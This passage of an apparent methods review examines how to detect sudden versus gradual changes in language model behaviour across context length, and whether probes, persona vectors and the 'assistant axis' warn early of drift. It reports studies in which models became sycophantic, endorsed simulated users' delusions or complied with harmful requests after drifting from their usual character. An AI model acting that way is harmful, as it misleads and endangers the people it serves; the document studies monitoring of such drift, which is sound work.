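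The probability seems to jump between 16 and 64 examples, but measuring it at every length in between would show it climbing by at most 2.5 percentage points per example. The log-odds also seem to speed up, but only because the gaps between readings get longer. Dividing each gain by the number of added examples gives 0.1 every time. This calculation works on published results, but it gives only an average for each gap. A single jump of 4.8 at the 40th example would also average 0.1 over the 48 examples between 16 and 64.

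On a logarithmic axis, which spaces these lengths equally, even the straight line in log-odds bends sharply upward.

A researcher who counts sampled answers can miss the early part of the curve. With 20 answers at each length, the chance of seeing no "Yes" is 78% at 16 examples and 69% across all three of the shortest lengths. The counts would then be something like 0, 0, 0, 12 and 20, which look like a break. But zero out of 20 is compatible with a true probability of "Yes" as high as 14%.

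The curve could also rise and fall between two readings. If the probability reached 70% at 30 examples, dropped to 20% at 50 and recovered to 60% at 64, the table would be the same.

Wide gaps between measurements are still common. *Vintix II* (2026) describes a model that learns new tasks from a demonstrator's recorded actions and rewards, and reports which actions the model chooses with 0, 10, 100 and 500 records. These measurements can show that the records affect the model's choices, but not whether the choices changed gradually between 100 and 500 records.

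The spacing also limits what researchers can learn about timing. If a probe's score and the model's answer both change between the readings at 16 and 64 examples, researchers can't tell which changed first.

### Does the largest step shrink?

The most direct check is to halve the spacing and see whether the largest step shrinks. The table compares the running example with an invented model whose probability of "Yes" stays at 12% up to 57 examples and is 88% from the 58th onwards:

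| Spacing between lengths | Largest step, smooth curve | Largest step, real jump |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76 points | 76 points |
| 20 | 38 points | 76 points |
| 10 | 23 points | 76 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 76 points |
| 1 | 2.5 points | 76 points |

Both models go from 12% to 88% in one step when sampled at a spacing of 40, but they are easy to tell apart at a spacing of 10.

If a dense sweep takes too much compute, the researcher can measure the midpoint of the gap with the largest step, then repeatedly measure the midpoint of whichever half contains more of the change. Starting from a gap of 48 examples, six measurements narrow it to a single example. This method finds only one switch and can miss a rise and fall elsewhere. Because the researcher chose where to look after seeing the data, the result should be confirmed with new examples and new test questions.

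Noise limits how much it helps to halve the spacing between tested lengths. With 100 sampled answers at each length, the difference between two neighbouring lengths near the crossover has a standard error of about 7 points, almost three times the true step of 2.5 points. At that noise level, the largest observed step stops shrinking even though the curve is smooth. Reading the answer probabilities directly removes this sampling noise, but the results will still vary with the test questions and the examples.

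If a jump remains when the researcher measures after every example, they can move the example where it occurs to another place in the context. If the jump moves with the example, that example was probably unusually informative. If the jump stays at the same context length, the prompt's length or format is more likely to be the cause. Measuring after each token of the example can locate the jump more precisely.

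### What averaging hides

Suppose every context produces an instant switch from 0% to 100%, but at a different length. If the switch points follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on 60 with a scale of 10 examples, the average over many contexts is

average p(N) = σ((N − 60) / 10) = σ(−6 + 0.1N)

This is the same curve as in the running example, where every context changes steadily, so no amount of averaged data could tell the two cases apart. Looking at individual contexts would, because at 60 examples all the steady contexts would be at 50%, while about half the sudden ones would be at 0% and half at 100%.

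Averaging greedy answers can cause the opposite mistake, making a gradual change look like a break. If the difference between two answers' scores changes steadily in every context but always crosses zero at 60 examples, all the greedy answers switch there and their average jumps.

Error bars don't always reveal the problem. *When Context Sticks* bases its error bars on the standard error, which is the spread of the trials divided by the square root of their number. With 100 trials, the standard error is a tenth of the spread. These bars show how precisely the experiment measured the average, but not how much individual trials differed.

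Psychologists have argued about this for decades. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's early warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In a classic 2004 paper, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that an animal starts responding suddenly, once its evidence passes a threshold, and that learning curves look gradual because researchers average animals that switch at different times. They surveyed individual records and found changes more abrupt than theories of gradual learning suggest.

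Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this with rats that received food after a sound or a light. He fitted a curve to each of 22 rats' responses over 360 trials, using a formula that can describe either a gradual rise or a step. Rats took an average of 129 trials to go from 10% to 90% of their final response rate, but the range was 7 to 357, so a few may have changed quickly while others took nearly the whole experiment.

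Harris then used Gallistel's method to find the most abrupt change in each rat's record, lined up the records at those points and averaged them. The average showed a sharp jump. But when he generated artificial records from smooth curves fitted to the same rats' data, added random noise and repeated the analysis, he got almost the same jump. The method tends to pick a trial where the noise happened to go up, so when the records are lined up there, the upward noise adds up instead of canceling out.

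Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, suggest a common approach, lining up individual learning curves at the point where each reaches a set criterion. If the curves are noisy, this too could create a jump. A researcher studying a language model can avoid this by using one set of test questions to find the alignment point and plotting the results for another set.

Moore and Kuchibhotla also recommend graded measurements over yes-or-no ones. Mice learning not to lick after a certain tone began to hesitate long before a count of their licks showed a change. Similarly, the log-odds of a model's answer can show a gradual shift before the printed answer changes.

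Some individual learning curves do seem to have real breaks. Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements, in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*. Several power laws joined end to end explained the curves significantly better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance typically dropped briefly at a transition and then rose above its earlier level. Averaging over people would blur such a drop, and widely spaced measurements could miss it. But the comparison with a single power law doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

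Averaging along a single record can also hide breaks. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a moving average that ran across the breaks between training sessions produced a smooth S-shaped curve that hid the effects of those breaks. With language models, a moving average that runs across two conversation turns, or two kinds of example, could do the same.

### Four ways to search for a break

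Statisticians have several methods for finding change points. Two invented series of eight readings show how they work. The step series is 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, and the climb is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Both average 4.5.

Segmented regression fits one line before a candidate position τ and another after it:

y(N) = a + bN + c·max(0, N − τ) + d·[N > τ]

The bracket equals 1 when N is greater than τ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c is the change in slope, and d is the size of the jump. The researcher tries every possible τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the climb, c and d are zero, and for the step series, d is 7 and both slopes are zero. Setting d to zero forces the lines to meet, which gives a kink without a jump, as Park and colleagues looked for in their grid experiment.

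Whether segmented regression finds a break can depend on the scale. In the running example, it finds no break in the log-odds but would find kinks in the probabilities, because a few straight pieces fit an S-shaped curve better than one line does.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up each reading's distance from the overall average ȳ:

S(k) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (yᵢ − ȳ)

For the step series, the sums are −3.5, −7, −10.5, −14, −10.5, −7, −3.5 and 0. They are furthest from zero after the fourth reading, just before the jump. For the climb, the sums are −3.5, −6, −7.5, −8, −7.5, −6, −3.5 and 0, and they are also furthest from zero after the fourth reading. A standard CUSUM test compares the data with a constant level, so a steady climb can also give a significant result. Such a result is evidence of a change, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden.

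*Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) reports the same weakness in a more elaborate method, which applies CUSUM to many randomly chosen stretches of the data. In simulations with straight slopes, the method detected almost no breaks when the slope was gentle, but it detected false breaks when the slope was steeper, often near the middle.

Penalised segmentation divides the series into segments and chooses the division that minimises

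total cost = Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of breaks)

The method can measure the variation within a segment by summing its readings' squared distances from their average. The penalty β for each break stops the method from putting a break after every reading. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced the PELT algorithm, which finds the best division exactly. PELT saves time by discarding positions that can no longer be the last break in the best solution.

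The number of breaks it finds depends on the penalty:

| Penalty β | Breaks in the step series | Breaks in the climb |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At a penalty of 10, PELT would report one break in the same place in both series. Varying the penalty distinguishes them, because extra breaks don't improve the fit to the step series but let a staircase of flat segments follow the climb more closely. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that covers a range of penalties. Researchers can also change the cost function to measure distances from a line fitted to each segment, in which case the climb has no breaks at any penalty.

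The number of breaks found in real data can be just as sensitive to the penalty. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, about every six hours for two months. She measured how similar the posts in each sample were to one another and how far the average post had moved since the previous sample, then removed the linear trend from each series and applied PELT. As the penalty tripled, the number of breaks fell from 22 to 12 to 5 in the first series and from 17 to 5 to 3 in the second.

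Kopteva calls the breaks candidates. Before treating one as a real transition, she would look for a change in another measurement and several readings on each side of the break. At the highest penalty, five breaks remained in the first series and three in the second, and each of the three fell within about two days of one of the five. This is some support, but about a third of the two-month period lies within two days of those five breaks, and both series come from the same posts.

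Bayesian change-point models give a probability for each possible position:

P(τ | data) ∝ P(τ) × P(data | τ)

P(τ) is the probability of a break at τ before seeing the data, and P(data | τ) is the probability of the readings if the break is there. To judge whether there is a break at all, the researcher averages P(data | τ) over all positions, weighting each by P(τ). Suppose the readings are 50 times as probable with a break at N = 40 as with no break, but practically impossible with a break at any of the other 99 positions. If all 100 positions were equally likely beforehand, the readings are on average half as probable with a break as without one, which is slight evidence against a break.

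These models still depend on their assumptions about the noise. They should be judged on where they place the breaks as well as how many they find. In one simulation in *Non-segmental Bayesian Detection of Multiple Change-points* (2022), a rival method found the right number of breaks more often but put them in the wrong places.

### Why ordinary p-values mislead

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the position of the break before seeing the data. Suppose the changes in log-odds after each added example are independent and normally distributed. The chance that a particular change is at least 2.5 standard deviations above average is 0.6%, but the chance that at least one of 100 changes is that large is 46%. A researcher who picks the largest change and tests it as if they had chosen it in advance will often find a break in a smooth curve.

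Searching many positions for a break requires a higher threshold than testing just one. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) uses a threshold of 2.84 standard errors for a 5% false-positive rate when scanning 100 points, whereas a two-sided test at one position chosen in advance would use 1.96.

Researchers often estimate the margin of error for a jump's location by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on resampled data. *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) argues that standard bootstraps don't give valid intervals for the location of a jump in an otherwise smooth curve, and proposes a smoothed version.

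Readings from a single growing context are also correlated, so a long run of high readings can look like a new level. If the 20th example is unusually persuasive, it can raise every later reading. When the noise in neighbouring readings has a correlation of 0.8, and that correlation fades steadily with distance, 100 readings estimate the average about as precisely as 11 independent ones.

Ignoring correlation can produce many false breaks. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) found that PELT and wild binary segmentation both overcounted breaks in correlated series, though PELT was more resistant. Noise whose behaviour changes along the series can produce even more false breaks. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) simulated series with this kind of noise, each with 500 readings and two true breaks. On average, PELT found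 118 breaks, while four of the five other methods found between two and just over three.

One remedy for correlation between nearby readings is to thin the data. In a separate test, Kopteva checked whether some orderings of three distances between groups of posts were more common than others. The p-value was 0.006 with all 106 readings from May, but 0.085 with only every fourth reading. Either the correlation had made the evidence look stronger than it was, or the remaining 27 readings were too few to detect a real pattern.

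Another approach is to test what each new reading adds. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* predicts each reading from earlier ones and searches the prediction errors for breaks. For a growing context, a simple version is to analyse the change in log-odds from one example to the next. A jump appears as one unusually large change, and a kink as a lasting shift in the average change. If each example adds an independent amount of evidence, these changes are independent even though the log-odds are not.

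Researchers can also include the correlation in the model, but overestimating or underestimating it makes detection less reliable. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* warns that assuming much too little correlation can increase false positives. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026), assuming even moderate correlation where there was none reduced the detection rate for small changes to almost zero.

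Smooth drift and correlated noise can also look alike. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) presents a method that allows for drift, correlated noise and sudden changes together. In simulations with slow waves and no breaks, the method misclassified the waves as correlated noise about half the time, which led to more false breaks.

One simulation, similar to the one Harris ran for his rats, can account for the search, the correlation and the curved shape. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the log-odds, then measures the size of the remaining errors and the correlation between neighbouring ones. They then generate perhaps 1,000 artificial series by adding noise with the same size and correlation to the smooth curve, and run the entire search for a break on each. If 12 of the 1,000 contain a break at least as strong as the one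 in the real data, the p-value is about 0.01. If the data are counts of sampled answers, the artificial series should consist of counts too.

The result depends on the choice of smooth curve. A curve that is too stiff fits badly even without a break, so the test may detect a break that isn't there. A very flexible curve can fit a real jump closely enough to hide it. *State-domain Change Point Detection for Nonlinear Time Series Regression* (2019) develops a formal test of the null hypothesis that the curve is smooth, with no shape specified, against the alternative that it has at least one jump.

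### Comparing whole output distributions

A researcher may not know in advance which answer will change. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that doesn't require choosing an answer to track. They varied one quantity in equal steps and compared the model's output distributions on either side of each candidate point. A peak in the distance between them marks a possible transition.

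For each candidate, they averaged the distributions at the L nearest values of T on the left, and did the same on the right. They mostly used a distance called the linear dissimilarity, which can be written as

D = ½ Σₓ [p(x) − q(x)]² / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the average probabilities of the text x on the left and the right. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. The sum runs over every possible text, so the researchers estimated it from generated samples and the probabilities the model assigned to those samples.

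In one test, models had to judge whether the statement that T is larger than 42 was true or false. The test used 10,280 outputs for each value of T. The distance peaked around 42 for an instruction-trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and for a chat version of Llama 3. It stayed flat for the base models, which had no such training, so they showed no sign of comparing the numbers.

When the prompt was only a number, the four Pythia models in the test had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Their tokenisers appear to be the cause, since they encode numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 onward as two. The Llama and Mistral models split numbers differently and had no peak there. A sudden change in output can therefore be real and still have a trivial cause. An experimenter who numbers the examples in a prompt could run into the same problem.

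A peak doesn't have to be a break, however. When L is 1 and the values of T are a small distance δT apart, many such distances are approximately

D ≈ ½ f″(1) × F(T) × (δT)²

where f″(1) is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly a distribution changes as T changes. For a yes/no answer, it is

F(N) = (slope of the log-odds)² × p(1 − p)

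In the running example, the slope of the log-odds is always 0.1, but p(1 − p) is largest at the crossover, so the Fisher information is 14 times as large at 60 examples as at 20. The method would therefore find a peak at 60 examples, about 35 examples wide at half its height, despite the constant slope.

Arnold and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the sampling temperature of a small Pythia model. One of the two peaks they found, at a temperature of about 0.5, resembled a peak from a basic model that picks words by overall frequency, regardless of the words around them. They suggest that "crossover" may describe this peak better than "phase transition".

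The formula also sharpens the spacing check. For a smooth change, halving the spacing should divide D by about four. At the crossover of the running example, D is 0.0025 when the two lengths are two examples apart and 0.0006 when they are one apart. For the invented jump from 12% to 88%, D is 0.58 at both spacings.

Larger values of L make the method less sensitive to isolated outliers. When Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia models saved at different stages of training, some peaks at L = 1 came from a single saved model whose output differed sharply from that of the models saved just before and after it. They checked for this by comparing those two neighbouring models with each other. But a larger L also spreads even an instant change over several candidate points.

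They varied a number in the prompt, the temperature and the stage of training, but not the number of examples. The method should apply directly to context length, but the distance could also peak because the model changed its wording or format.

### A protocol for context length

The running example shows how a full test for a break might work. The sizes below are illustrative.

1. Before taking any readings, the researcher chooses the target answer, its alternative and the context lengths, here every length from 0 to 100. They also decide how large a break has to be to matter, for instance a jump of 1 in log-odds at a single example.
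2. They draw 20 sets of examples and put each in a random order. Order matters because a break at 40 examples might only reflect a difference between the 40th and 41st. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measures how sharply a sequence of worked solutions turns from one subject or method to another, on the hypothesis that abrupt turns disrupt learning. Putting some of the same sets in a second order helps separate the effect of length from the effect of particular examples.
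3. At each length, they measure the log-odds for 40 test questions and remove each question before adding the next example. This gives 80,800 readings. They use half the questions for fitting and keep the other half for testing.
4. For each ordering separately, they fit a smooth curve, b + γN^(1−α), a kinked line and a line with a step. They then compare the three on the held-out questions.
5. They repeat the whole procedure on artificial series generated from the smooth fits, to see how often the kinked or stepped line wins by as much when there is no break.
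6. If a break remains, they move or replace the example at that point, check how the text divides into tokens, and repeat the test with new sets of examples.

The fifth step is necessary because the held-out questions and the fitting questions share the same context. Holding out questions protects against quirks of the questions, but an unusually persuasive example in that context will affect both sets.

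In the running example, the smooth fit would recover b = −6, γ = 0.1 and α = 0, and the best-fitting step would be close to zero. The researcher could then report that the change was smooth, apart from any jump too small for the test to detect reliably. They can find that limit by adding jumps of known size to the artificial series. With only the original five lengths, this comparison would be nearly useless, because the line with a step has four adjustable numbers (the starting level, the slope, and the position and size of the step) and could fit five readings closely whether or not there was a break.

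If the stepped line instead fits better than the smooth curve in most orderings, but the step falls at a different length each time, then individual contexts switch suddenly and the smooth curve is an artefact of averaging them. A step at the same length in every ordering, whatever the examples, would suggest a cause tied to length itself, such as numbering or tokenisation.

The researcher can run the same analysis on a probe's raw score in the same contexts. The lead in each context is the position of the answer's break minus the position of the probe's break, and resampling whole contexts gives the lead's margin of error. If neither series has a break, the researcher can compare when each has covered, say, a quarter of its total change. Both calculations use the complete series, which isn't available to an alarm in a live conversation.

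## Do these measurements give early warning in long conversations?

A measurement gives early warning in the strict sense if it triggers an alarm before the output changes, using only the readings taken so far and a threshold that keeps false alarms below a stated rate. This limit matters because nothing goes wrong in many conversations. The measurement must also work in new conversations and other models. Many published signals correlate with later problems, but correlation is much easier to show than early warning.

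### Why a correlation found afterwards is not a warning

Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations end with the model badly out of character, and a probe's score dropped beforehand in 16 of those 20. If the score also dropped in 98 of the 980 ordinary conversations, an alarm based on it would go off 114 times, and only 16 of those alarms (14%) would precede a failure. Someone who studied only the 20 failures would find the drop in 80% of them but would miss the 98 false alarms.

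Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that studying only failures can even create a false warning signal. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards collapse, and selected 266 that collapsed by chance. Two common warning signs, the variance of the population's size and the correlation between neighbouring readings, tended to rise just before those collapses. A population has to move far from its usual size before it collapses, and that movement raises both measures. Yet at that point the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

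Testing the alarm on every conversation, including those in which the answers don't change, would show how often it gives false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) plots the trade-off between missed events and false alarms as a curve, which shows the rate of each at a given threshold.

A signal can also predict which tasks are hard without predicting which attempts will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that had tried the same tasks several times. In one dataset, a predictor based only on how often the same model's other attempts at a task had failed reached an AUROC of 0.945 across all attempts. It used no information from the attempt in progress, so among attempts by one model at one task it did no better than chance.

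The researchers then compared successes and failures of the same model on the same task. Linear probes on the models' internal vectors, read after one to ten turns, had an average AUROC of 0.509 in one open model and 0.513 in another. The probes may have missed a weak signal, but the data for the second model rule out an AUROC above about 0.55. In simulations with that model, stopping failing attempts early was worthwhile only when the AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93. In one dataset, the AUROC of predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

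The timing of a measurement can also make a method look more accurate than it would be in live use. One earlier method took its readings a quarter of the way through each attempt, which nobody can do live because the final length isn't known. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that this raised its AUROC to 0.63, from 0.57 at a fixed turn.

A signal may also come early because it is wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect whether a model had enough information to answer, then applied them unchanged to conversations. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too soon that the model had enough information. A researcher who measured only how early the probes fired might have mistaken these errors for early warning. Probes trained on conversations did far better, with an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier that read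 only the text of the user's messages reached 0.91. An internal warning signal therefore needs to outperform a simple text classifier.

### A collapse that left the replies looking sound

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested for early warning in the strict sense. Its first experiment used 48 arithmetic word problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time, one per turn. In one version the model saw the whole dialogue, including its own earlier replies, and in the other it saw only the user's messages.

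Keeping the replies lowered success at the final turn from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's success rate fell from 96% to 85%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Şenol then checked whether three properties of the earlier replies were related to failure at the end. None of them requires knowing the right answer:

- Consistency measures how often repeated samples give the same answer.
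- Coherence measures how rarely neighbouring steps of the reasoning contradict each other.
- Stability measures how alike the repeated samples are in wording.

After adjustment for the model, the turn, the information revealed and the length of the context, the first three measures' correlations with failure were between −0.05 and 0.02. A fourth measure compared versions of the conversation with and without the model's old replies. It counted the turns at which the model was ready to answer without those replies but still asked for more information with them. This count predicted moderately well whether the model would still be asking at the end (AUROC 0.63). This difference between the two versions at the last turn before the end was a slightly better predictor on its own (0.67), so the count mostly recorded a delay that had already begun.

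The second experiment used dialogues of 100 turns. Each turn reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. Exact software computed every right answer. Şenol matched the difficulty to each model beforehand, so that harder questions could not explain a fall in accuracy. Three models each went through 30 dialogues, once with the full history and once with a correct summary of the current state in its place:

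| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. The summary shortens the context, removes old mistakes and supplies the correct state, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

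GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08 between the first five turns and the last twenty, but its replies otherwise gave little sign of the decline. Stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and coherence, which started at 0.54, lost only 0.07. Consistency started at 0.79 and ended at 0.64, but it rose for a while as accuracy halved. A model with the wrong stock count can keep reasoning soundly from it, so its replies can agree with one another and all be wrong.

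### Five detectors and no reliable alarm

Şenol turned these scores into alarms by averaging each one over the last 20 turns and passing the averages to five standard detectors. Two of them, CUSUM and Page–Hinkley, work in much the same way. EWMA gives recent readings more weight, DDM detects a rising error rate, and ADWIN compares older readings with newer ones.

He set each threshold on dialogues of constant difficulty, choosing the most sensitive value that gave a false alarm in at most 5% of them. Other dialogues contained scheduled changes in difficulty, and an alarm within 33 turns of a change counted as a detection. To count as early warning, a signal also had to trigger its alarm before the accuracy-based alarm, and do so across models.

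No signal passed. With the full history, accuracy also collapsed in the constant-difficulty dialogues, so the data meant to define normal behaviour included the failure. In most set-ups, no threshold for accuracy met the 5% limit. The other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

The dialogues with correct summaries made a fairer test, because they had no background collapse. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. For Llama, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a scheduled change, but also in 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma, the counts were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12.

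The original monitor couldn't sound an alarm before turn 40, so Şenol later tried a version without that delay. For GPT-4o-mini, the coherence alarm sounded before the accuracy alarm in three of the five dialogues where both sounded. It came first less often for Llama, in neither of two such dialogues, and for Gemma, in one of seven.

A single conversation may simply contain too little data. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a threshold on the average could detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

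δ ≥ (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

Here W is the number of turns in the average, m is the number of dialogues pooled, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80%, W is 20 and the monitor checks only once, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points with one dialogue, 10 with six and 5 with 18. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and the total false-alarm rate must stay at 5%, the smallest detectable drops rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

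The detectors did worse than this bound. In simulations of a single dialogue, they reached an 80% detection rate only when accuracy dropped by about 50 points, whereas the scheduled changes lowered it by 10 to 30 points. The initial collapse was about 50 points, but most of it happened before there were 20 turns to average.

Twelve uneventful dialogues are also too few to confirm a low false-alarm rate. If none of the 12 sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 5% would take 59 uneventful dialogues with no alarms.

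All of Şenol's signals came from the text of the replies. He did not record internal activations or the log-probability of a target answer, so his null result doesn't cover them. His bound doesn't apply to them either, because it assumes each reading is just right or wrong. A graded reading such as log-odds might reveal a drift in a single conversation. The models he tested were also fairly weak. He couldn't include a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because even his hardest questions were too easy for it.

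### Reading a model's character from its activations

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025 to monitor traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A persona vector is the model's average activation on replies that show a trait minus its average on replies that don't (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Projecting a new activation onto this vector gives a score for the trait. Chen and colleagues take this score just before a reply begins and compare it with how strongly the reply shows the trait.

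A score taken just before the reply begins could in principle be used to stop a bad reply. But the log-probabilities of the reply's first token are available at the same position, so the score comes no earlier than they do. A correlation between the score and the reply is therefore an association at one context length, and it does not show that the score changes before the output does.

Two later studies checked persona scores against instructions of varying strength. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the scores rose with the level of a trait requested in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), though only weakly for hallucination. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested ten levels of each of six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a straight line explained at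 least 90% of the variation for every trait. But both checks compare the scores with explicit requests, which anyone can read in the prompt, rather than with what the model went on to do.

Karny and colleagues then built a chat window that showed the six scores and updated them after each user message, before the reply. They assigned 246 people to this display, to a fixed display based only on the system prompt, or to no display. After chatting for ten minutes, everyone rated the chatbot on the six traits. Ratings from people with either display were closer to the activation scores than ratings from people with none (standardised difference 0.36), and they were closer with the updating display than with the fixed one (0.32).

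The study compared people's ratings with the same scores that the displays had shown, so it can't show that the displays helped anyone recognise the chatbot's actual behaviour. One participant ignored the updating display, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score had been negative at every turn. In the study, this counts as the participant's mistake, but without independent ratings of the replies, the score could equally have been wrong.

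Some internal signals indicate what a model will write later in the same reply. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites work in which probes decoded a reasoning model's final answer well before the model wrote it. That early warning spanned one stretch of reasoning, not several turns of conversation.

### Drift along the assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a measure of a model's character across whole conversations. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation for the model's normal helpful manner minus the average over all the roles. A low projection onto this axis means the model is far from its usual character.

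Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the average projection stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, it fell well below that range. The published curves average over conversations, so they don't show whether the projection drifted gradually in individual conversations or dropped suddenly at a different turn in each.

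The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. An alarm would have to predict the movement. These figures suggest that much of the apparent drift may be the model responding to what the user has just written. A useful further test would be whether earlier projections improve the prediction once the latest message is known.

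One of their experiments measured the projection onto the axis one turn before the outcome. They combined 275 role instructions with 10 harmless questions, recorded the projection during the first reply, and followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests. The model complied more often on the second turn when its first reply was further from its normal character. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection explained 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance.

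This signal comes before the harmful reply, but it hasn't been shown to come before signs in the output. The role instruction was in the context from the start, and the first reply had probably already revealed the role. Lu and colleagues did not compare the projection with a reading of that reply or with the log-odds of complying, and they reported no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Distance from the normal character also reveals little about the direction of the shift. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the demon complied more often. The axis may be better at identifying conversations that are unlikely to turn harmful, since replies near the normal end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

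The evidence that the axis influences behaviour is stronger. Whenever the projection h·v fell below a limit τ, the researchers raised it back to the limit:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis. Applying this limit in 8 layers of one model and 16 of another cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a bad character, with no loss on four tests of ability. However, the limit was about the average projection of normal replies, so roughly half of those would trigger a warning based on it. False triggers do little harm when each leads only to a small correction, but this many would make the warning useless.

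In the case studies, the projection slid as a model grew steadily more willing to endorse a simulated user's delusions or isolation. The researchers chose those conversations because they went wrong, so these cases can't show how often a similar slide ends harmlessly.

### A formula for when the answer will turn

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a formula for when a model's output changes from desirable to undesirable. The formula uses three vectors from a late layer. C is the average over the tokens of the conversation so far, B is the average over six example phrases that are desirable, and D is the average over six that are undesirable. For a question about the shape of the Earth, the phrases include "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat".

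If C·D is larger than C·B, the conversation is already closer to the undesirable phrases, and the formula predicts an immediate turn. Otherwise the number of steps before the turn is

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

For example, if C·B = 2, C·D = 1, B·B = 3 and B·D = 4, the fraction is −1 / −1 = 1 and the exponential is exp(2 − 3) = 0.37, so n* is 0.37, which rounds up to one step. If B·B were larger than B·D, desirable output would reinforce itself and never turn undesirable.

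The main test used three contested questions and seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether the turn would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. A separate check, which classified whole sentences by meaning, agreed in 16 of 18 cases. Negation caused both disagreements, because "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" have nearly the same vector.

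The 21 cases are far from independent, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be. The same three questions recur in every model, and six of the seven models have 410 million parameters or fewer. Johnson and Huo compare their result with a coin toss, but if most cases fell into one class, always guessing that class would also score well. They picked the reference phrases by hand, and other phrases would change B and D. The formula also made its prediction after the model had generated the first token of its answer, so the prediction was not made entirely in advance.

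Sorting cases into immediate and delayed mostly tests whether C·D exceeds C·B. The rest of the formula, including the exponential, sets the length of the delay, and the 19 correctly sorted cases are not evidence that it predicts that length. The test also didn't include a comparison with the simplest alternative, the log-odds of the undesirable phrases against the desirable ones as continuations of the question. Those log-odds could be obtained from the same models with little computation. If the log-odds sorted the cases equally well, the formula would add nothing to a measurement that researchers already have.

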